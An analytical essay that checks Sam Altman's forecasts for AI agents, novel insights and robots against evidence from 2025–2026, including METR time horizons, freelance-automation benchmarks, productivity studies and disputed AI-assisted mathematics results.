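# Sam Altman's 2025–2027 forecasts: agents, novel insights and robots

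## What Altman forecast, and how the forecasts can be scored

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 10 June 2025 he published *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay on his personal blog about the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularize the word "singularity" for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The word usually suggests a violent break, but Altman argues that the change will be more gradual. In his account, each new ability amazes people, then becomes routine, and then is the least they expect, while daily life carries on.

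Early in the essay, Altman sets out a timetable for 2025 to 2027. "2025 has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work," he writes, adding that programming will never be the same. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a terminal. He writes that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", but only that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real ...".

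Altman's wording gets less confident each year, from "has seen" for 2025 to "will likely" for 2026 and "may" for 2027. The 2025 sentence isn't really a forecast, because it describes a year that was already almost half over. Its only prediction, about programming, has no date. That leaves two forecasts in the essay. Whether Altman foresaw agents has to be judged from what he wrote in January.

### The same timetable in other words

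Altman posted *Reflections* on 5 January 2025, California time. He wrote that the first AI agents "may" start to "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a material difference to what companies produce. The quotation marks around "join the workforce" are his own, a small sign that he meant the phrase loosely. Readers took it fairly literally. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) reported that some companies were excited about using agents in place of expensive humans. Newport was assessing Altman's January sentence when he later concluded, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, that agents had failed to do so.

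Altman's January sentence was about agents changing companies' output, while his June sentence was only about agents doing real cognitive work. An agent that fixes one bug for one programmer meets the June standard but not the January one. Over those five months, Altman became more confident about agents but claimed less for them. In his February post *Three Observations*, he described a "relatively-junior virtual coworker" in software, able to handle tasks of up to a couple of days but needing a lot of supervision and surprisingly bad at some things. He expected such an agent "eventually" and gave no year.

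In May, Altman covered all three years at an event run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. According to Sequoia Capital's transcript, an audience member had asked where most of the value would come from over the next 12 months, which probably explains why his answer focused on economics. He expected 2025 to be a year of agents doing work, with coding the dominant category. For 2026 he expected AIs "discovering new stuff", and said that "maybe" they would make "some very large scientific discoveries" or help people make them. His guess for 2027 was that robots would go "from a curiosity to a serious economic creator of value". This was the boldest version of his timetable, but he immediately described it as an off-the-top-of-his-head guess.

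A few weeks later he made a more modest forecast. At the data company Snowflake's conference on 2 June, eight days before the essay, he said he would bet that 2026 would bring agents that help to discover new knowledge "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways". BigDATAwire's report of the talk, *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025), also has him saying that agents at the time could automate repetitive, low-level cognitive work over short stretches. This suggests that he didn't mean very much by "real cognitive work" on 10 June.

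In August, the interviewer Cleo Abram asked Altman a question from Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe. Collison wanted to know in which year a general-purpose language model would make a significant scientific discovery, leaving aside mathematics and specialized systems. Altman answered that "the definition of 'significant' matters a lot", according to The Singju Post's transcript, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025). He said the discovery might come in early 2026 by some people's standards and not until late 2027 by others'. He would bet that by late 2027 most people would agree it had happened.

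His reasoning rests on what researchers call the time horizon. This is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Altman used mathematics as his example, although Collison had excluded it. A year earlier, he said, models could do competition problems that take a professional mathematician seconds or minutes. OpenAI's newest system had just reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a problem takes about an hour and a half. A significant new theorem might take a top mathematician a thousand hours, which is nearly 700 times as long, or between nine and ten doublings. Altman thought that continuing to scale the models would close this gap. He was less hopeful about science that needs new instruments and experiments, because "the real world is slow and messy".

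OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), dated 6 November and signed "OpenAI", was the company's statement and the last of the year. It lowers the expectation for 2026 to AI "capable of making very small discoveries" and predicts more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", while admitting that the company could be wrong. Altman did not sign it, so it is weaker evidence of his own view than the talks are, though a chief executive can hardly disown it.

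For 2026, then, there are five versions to choose from. Imagine that the only achievement by the end of the year had been one small result, correct and new, of interest to a few dozen specialists:

| Date in 2025 | Source | What was forecast | Would the small result be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Sequoia Capital | "New stuff", and "maybe" very large discoveries | Yes for the expectation, no for the "maybe" |
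| 2 June | BigDATAwire | Help with new knowledge, in small ways | Yes |
| 10 June | Altman | "Novel insights", likely | Depends on what an insight is |
| August | The Singju Post | By late 2027, a discovery most people call significant | No |
| 6 November | OpenAI | "Very small discoveries" | Yes |

A critic who quotes the May talk and a defender who quotes the November statement can therefore agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts. If AI had made a very large discovery in 2026, the "maybe" in May would instead look prescient and the November statement too cautious, because OpenAI had not expected even "more significant" discoveries until two years later.

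### Weak and strong readings

Even a single version of a forecast like this can be read weakly or strongly. It is true on the weak reading if at least one system does what was forecast at least once, and on the strong reading only if systems do it reliably, across varied cases, with a measurable effect on output.

The wording of the June essay favors the weak reading. All three sentences are about an "arrival", and a thing arrives when the first example appears. The rest of the essay supports the strong reading, because Altman writes about whole classes of jobs going away and the world getting richer very quickly, and a single demonstration would do neither. Both readings seem fair to critics and admirers alike, so it matters to state which one is being used before looking at the evidence.

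Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, noticed the problem within days. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* he called the timetable "a bold prediction, modulo the 'may'" and modulo the values of "tasks in the real world" and "novel insights". "Modulo" here means "setting aside", and he sets aside most of the prediction's content. But later in the same post he treats the timetable as a firm prediction, asking how anyone can expect robots by 2028 and superintelligence by 2035 and still think that people will mostly go on doing what they usually do. That is a reasonable way to argue with the essay as a whole, but it shows how easily a careful reader can switch from the hedged reading to the firm one.

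In July 2026 Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", because the economy has so much inertia and people keep buying from the same companies. The two remarks are compatible if the first was about what the systems can do and the second was about how fast businesses change. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* pointed out that he did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considered wrong.

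### The baseline test

The baseline test checks whether a forecast was already true on the day its author made it. If it was, the forecast deserves little credit for being right.

Taken literally, Altman's robot forecast for 2027 describes something robots could already do when he made it. Industrial robots had been welding car bodies for decades, and robot vacuums were cleaning carpets. He must have meant something narrower, but readers have had to guess what. TechRadar assumed the robots would need to be humanoid because the world is built for people. Altman mentions humanoid robots later in the essay, in a passage about robots that build other robots, but his 2027 forecast doesn't require them. In the May talk, he gave a different condition, serious economic value, which a wheeled warehouse robot could meet.

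The "novel insights" forecast is harder to score. Altman never defines the phrase, but a workable definition is a correct, non-trivial result that no person had found before. Systems were already close to meeting it when he wrote. Digital Watch's article on the essay, *Sam Altman predicts AI will discover new ideas*, noted that researchers were using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to generate new hypotheses, and mentioned Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. Generating hypotheses doesn't settle whether AI had met the definition, because a hypothesis is not yet a result. But a looser definition makes it more likely that AI had met it before June 2025, and makes the forecast less informative.

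### Putting a number on "likely" and "may"

Weather forecasters had this argument long before anyone had it about AI. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", so that they issued the forecast that would score well in place of the one they believed. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted forecasters to state a probability and take a penalty equal to the squared distance between that probability and what happened. For a single yes-or-no event the penalty is

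(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. This is the form on the *Brier Score* page of scores, a software library for checking forecasts; Brier's original adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together and so runs up to 2.

Altman gave no probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Take "likely" as 0.7 and "may" as 0.4, with a coin flip for comparison:

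| Forecast | p | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel insights in 2026 ("likely") | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Robots in 2027 ("may") | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the robot row, if "may" means 0.4, Altman scores worse if the robots arrive than if they don't, and worse than a coin flip, because a probability of 0.4 means the robots are more likely not to arrive. Anyone who credits him with predicting robots is reading "may" as a probability above one half.

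Overstating confidence raises a forecaster's expected penalty under this rule. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and says so can expect an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty instead raises it to 0.30. A forecaster who uses vague words can still score well, because a friendly reader can choose the number afterwards. If the reader takes "may" to mean 0.8 when the robots come and 0.2 when they don't, the penalty is 0.04 either way.

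It isn't clear that "may" should be converted to a probability at all. The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran, in a passage reproduced by cyberwar.nl (2012), used "likely" for anything better than an even chance and "might" or "may" when the likelihood could not be assessed. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for intelligence analysts, Sherman Kent likewise uses "possible" to mean only that something is neither certain nor impossible, and "probably" to express a degree of likelihood. By those conventions, Altman gave his 2026 forecast a better than even chance, but for 2027 he said little more than that robots are possible.

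Brier also used a version of the baseline test. In his example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on his two-sided scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a person with no skill who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, and the forecaster gets credit for the difference. Altman's forecasts have no climate record to supply a baseline, but they can still be compared with what a well-informed person would have said. If AI had already produced a novel insight by June 2025, that person could have said 100% and scored 0, which is better than Altman's 0.09.

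Someone has to decide the value of o before any of these scores can be calculated. If one impressive robot is at work in one factory at the end of 2027, o is 1 on the weak reading and 0 on the strong one, and the formula does not determine which reading to use. OpenAI was more specific in the fall of 2025, when it announced the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. When it later reported that it had reached the goal, it explained the term as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That goal had a deadline and a description that outsiders could dispute, although OpenAI itself judged whether it had been met.

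## Agents: the claim about 2025 and the evidence since

People could already buy agents when Altman published his essay in June 2025. OpenAI had launched Deep Research in February. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), Deep Research searches the internet in many steps, changes course in response to what it finds, and writes and runs Python code to analyze data. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* says this takes 5 to 30 minutes, and the user can do something else in the meantime. Programmers also had OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, from its rival Anthropic. Both could edit a software project's files and run its tests.

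Altman's June sentence about agents therefore does badly on the baseline test. It was true when he wrote it, at least on the weak reading, and anyone who followed the industry could have written it. His January sentence deserves a bit more credit because none of these three products was public on 5 January. But Altman ran the company that released Deep Research within weeks.

Agents still fell well short of the strong reading of Altman's claim. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, wrote in March that agents couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step.

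### What an agent does

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. A language model writes a short plan and then a command, such as one to run the project's tests. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model uses the error message to revise its plan and write the next command. This repeats until the model judges the job finished or the agent reaches a set limit.

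An agent is more likely to fail when a task takes many steps. If each step works with probability p, and nothing repairs a mistake, the chance that n steps all work is pⁿ. With p = 0.98, an agent gets through 35 steps without an error only 49% of the time. Mistakes do less damage in programming because a failing test exposes them, and the agent can go back and fix them. There is no comparable test when an agent books the wrong hotel or misreads a figure in a market report.

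### What people measured in 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could operate websites by clicking and typing. It was the closest the company came that year to a general office worker. Newport describes it spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

In October, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents more broadly, on real freelance projects from start to finish. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the collection has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six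 projects, and ChatGPT agent's was 1.3%.

Those scores are very low, but the index leans heavily toward 3D modeling, architecture, video and graphic design. An agent could fail nearly all of its tasks and still be useful to someone who mostly works on memos and spreadsheets.

METR's randomized trial was more surprising, because it tested programming, where AI was supposed to be strong. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. They were 19% slower with it. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* gives the same figure. The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. The trial shows that programmers' estimates of their own speed-up are unreliable, but it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers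 in general, because it covered early-2025 models and people who already knew their code very well.

METR published a follow-up in February 2026, but the effect has become harder to measure. By July, METR (2026) considered it very difficult to run an experiment that estimates the effect accurately. One difficulty is that programmers who rely on agents have little reason to join a study that may randomly assign them to work without agents.

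### The case that the forecast failed

In January 2026, a year after Altman's *Reflections*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, considered Altman's prediction alongside two others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had said that ChatGPT would start doing things for people in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport concluded that none of this had happened and that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees.

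Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, supported his view, telling him that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that the underlying technology would never deliver. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had also spoken of "overpredictions going on in the industry" and preferred to call this the "Decade of the Agent".

Newport says that Karpathy "implicitly agreed" with Marcus, but that seems wrong to me as a reading of the two quotations.

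Marcus predicted that the approach would never work, while Karpathy expected it to take about ten years. Rapid progress in 2026 would be evidence against Marcus's prediction but consistent with Karpathy's.

Newport's article assesses the January post, so nothing in it contradicts the June essay. He concedes that Claude Code and Codex had become "impressively adept" at multi-step programming problems. On the weak reading, that is enough to satisfy the first half of the January sentence, about agents joining the workforce. His argument is much stronger against the second half, about agents materially changing what companies produce.

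Some of the best evidence for Newport's side comes from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, acknowledges that at the start of 2026 OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents "only in modest amounts". If agents had not yet transformed the daily work of the people building them, they probably hadn't transformed work at many other companies either.

### Why programming came first

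Agents advanced faster in programming than in other work largely because a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Grading those attempts costs much less when a test suite can do it than when a lawyer has to. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up in the same way.

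Agents did spread to other office work, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's legal, finance and recruiting staff switched to using Codex for most of their AI output around April 2026. In this case, the "equivalent of Claude Code" for other jobs, which Newport had found missing, was a coding agent. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex produced 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output among the company's business customers by June. Both figures count tokens, the fragments of text that models produce, and an agent uses far more tokens per job than a chatbot. The figures are therefore evidence of heavy use, but not much evidence of the work's value.

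### Freelance work in 2026

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, or from six projects to about 38. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 set the new record, while Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

Better models account for only part of the increase. The testers also gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate critic agent that sent work back for revision. The quality was still uneven. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. When the testers tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%.

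### Time horizons

METR's time horizons show a steeper climb. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, times them, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted at the time. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance on an eight-hour task.

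The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she had abandoned that forecast as far too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), citing The Information, put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

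| Measured | System | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | tdo |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Faisal |

METR changed its tasks over time, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The trend is more reliable than any single row. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon reported as 40 hours could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

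Equal multiples in time horizon may also not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but every system in the table was already past 30 minutes.

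### Judgment and real work

A program can grade most of METR's tasks. To see how far the gains extend beyond such tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended ones in November. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with finding no useful designs, unless the bar is quite low.

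In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) got a similar result by giving six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

OpenAI has the most detailed figures on agents in everyday use. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), however, researchers changed what they delegated. Some of the improvement may come from people learning what to ask for. Success also varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models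 to users.

OpenAI used an AI classifier in its September report to decide whether a task had succeeded. If the November figures come from the same method, they could be too high, because the automated judge did badly on the Remote Labor Index.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these undermine the famous chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those from real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models available in September, he puts the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

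OpenAI's published success rates support the same conclusion. A line through the 46% and 35% rates reaches 50% at a little over two hours and, if extended, 80% at about 15 minutes. So even at the more lenient 50% level, a working week on METR's tasks corresponds to roughly two hours of real research work.

Naam's exact ratios are less certain than the gap itself. He converted the METR figures in his comparison from a general index of AI capability instead of using direct measurements. He also lists "impossible tasks" among the objections he received. If more than a fifth of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague to complete, no agent could succeed on 80% of them. Still, METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, so nobody disputes that a large gap exists.

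### Effects on output

The January forecast was about what companies produce, and here the evidence is thinner. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

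1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

or 30%. Even an infinitely fast coder would then raise releases by only 56%, until review, testing and decisions about what to build sped up too.

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) also found no shift in the trend of US productivity growth. But it found that since late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Agents can't fully explain this difference, because that period begins more than two years before they went on sale.

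AI research may be the exception. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

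### Can 2026 vindicate a claim about 2025?

Altman's January forecast did not come true in 2025. He named a year, and a forecast that comes true a year late is still a miss, though a much smaller one than Newport thought. On the weak reading, the first half of the forecast was true of programming by the end of 2025, but there is little sign that the second half was true anywhere by then. The critics' broader claims also look weaker in 2026, now that agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. This weakens Newport's view that nobody knew how to build digital employees, and it weakens Marcus's "never" even more.

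The June essay's one real prediction about agents, that programming would never be the same, had no deadline, so evidence from 2026 counts too, and most of it favors Altman. By mid-August OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, called 2026 the year that this way of working "really took off" at OpenAI, as it had for almost everyone else. That supports the prediction about programming, but it places the change a year later than Altman had predicted in January.

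## Novel insights: from disputed claims to major proofs

Most of the evidence on Altman's forecast of "novel insights" in 2026 comes from mathematics, where, as in programming, a computer can often check the answer. At least one system was already producing correct, non-trivial and new results when he made the forecast in June 2025.

### AlphaEvolve and the baseline test

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) came out on 14 May, four weeks before Altman's essay. It describes a system that searches for algorithms by something like natural selection. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. A language model rewrites some of the best programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best go into the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the evaluator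 to the "fitness function" in evolution. The search can work even if most of the language model's changes are bad, because the evaluator filters them out.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the standard method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 matrices. According to Google DeepMind, nobody had improved on Strassen's result for 4×4 complex matrices in 56 years.

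By late May the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them and matched it on 36, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results with enough work.

On the weak reading, Altman's forecast was already true when he made it, so he deserves little credit for it. He would deserve more only if 2026 brought either much more important results or systems that needed much less help.

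### October 2025: solutions that already existed

The first big claim after the essay came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, by then in charge of OpenAI's science work, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved questions, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom objected that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted the post.

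Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and it can be hard when the paper uses different terminology. But it is retrieval, because someone had already found the result. A result is a discovery only if nobody had found it before, and confirming that is difficult and usually takes an expert who knows the literature.

Testing a model on questions whose answers are unpublished can rule out retrieval. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released such a test, First Proof, with ten problems from their own research. OpenAI solved about half of them in a week, with experts reviewing the output and asking the model to expand on some answers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. This was good evidence of ability, but the solutions weren't novel insights either, because the mathematicians already knew the answers.

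### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

A finer grid does better. On a grid of whole numbers, the point (5, 0) is at distance 5 from the center, but so is (3, 4), because 3² + 4² = 5². Allowing for signs and order, there are 12 such points. If the grid shrinks by a factor of 5, every point away from the edge has 12 others at distance exactly 1, which makes about 6n pairs. Some distances occur in many more directions than 5 does, and by choosing them well Erdős reached

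n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra exponent C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so this is only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3), which left a wide gap.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. This doesn't help with arrangements small enough to draw, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹. But the conjecture was about how the number of pairs grows as n becomes arbitrarily large, and for any fixed positive δ, n^(1 + δ) eventually exceeds the number of pairs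 in the grid.

The new construction starts from the old one. Each grid point (a, b) can be written as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers have their own primes, and the ordinary prime 5 splits into two of them, (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length exactly 1. So each ordinary prime that splits provides new steps of length 1, and Erdős got more of them by using more primes.

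The model kept the set of primes fixed and moved to larger and larger number systems, where one ordinary prime splits into more and more factors. In these systems each point has f coordinates, every one of them a complex number, and f grows without limit. The proof takes the points inside a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each, which puts them back on a flat sheet. No two points land on the same spot, and the chosen steps have length 1 in every coordinate, so they still have length 1 on the sheet. Suppose there are at most A^f points and at least ½B^f pairs, where A and B are fixed and B is larger than A. Then n points have at least

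½ n^(log B / log A)

pairs, and this exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

Keeping B above A is difficult because larger number systems usually bring complications that cancel the gain. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, explains that a theorem Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 provides an infinite sequence of number systems in which these complications stay limited.

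OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew this part of number theory, to check the proof, and he was soon convinced. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote their own version, which is a few pages long. Sawin simplified the argument so that it needs only one ordinary prime. Their worked example uses the prime 101 and gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute Erdős.

Sawin also explained why people had missed it. In any single number system, however large, the natural calculation gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size and found none.

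Unlike the October claim, this result counted as a discovery because it wasn't already in the literature. The tools were, some of them in closely related work that the model's paper didn't properly cite. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He was still relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he suspected that a fairly short list of hints could have led an expert to the counterexample.

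### Ten results in August

Around 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. They include better limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and the first known "non-sofic" group, an algebraic object that simpler finite ones can't approximate. Mikhail Gromov introduced the underlying idea in 1999. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total.

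Each result came with a formal proof in Lean, a program that checks every step. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of an unproved step, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's files had no such gaps.

This time the dispute was about credit. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also quoted Francesco Fournier-Facio, who found that the key step for the non-sofic group combined ideas from two recent papers. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of them, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI first said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later changed the wording.

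These are serious complaints about scholarship, but Miller and Fournier-Facio pointed to papers that contained steps toward the answers, while Bloom in October could point to papers that contained the answers themselves.

### Larger problems in the fall

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a perfectly smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

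Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had prompted its model only after information about their work reached the company. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort because of a rumor, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It recognized that the pair were first to obtain a related result about fluids without viscosity. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

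The problem in Williams's title is the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. Under the hypothesis, all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof for all of them in 17 million lines of Lean.

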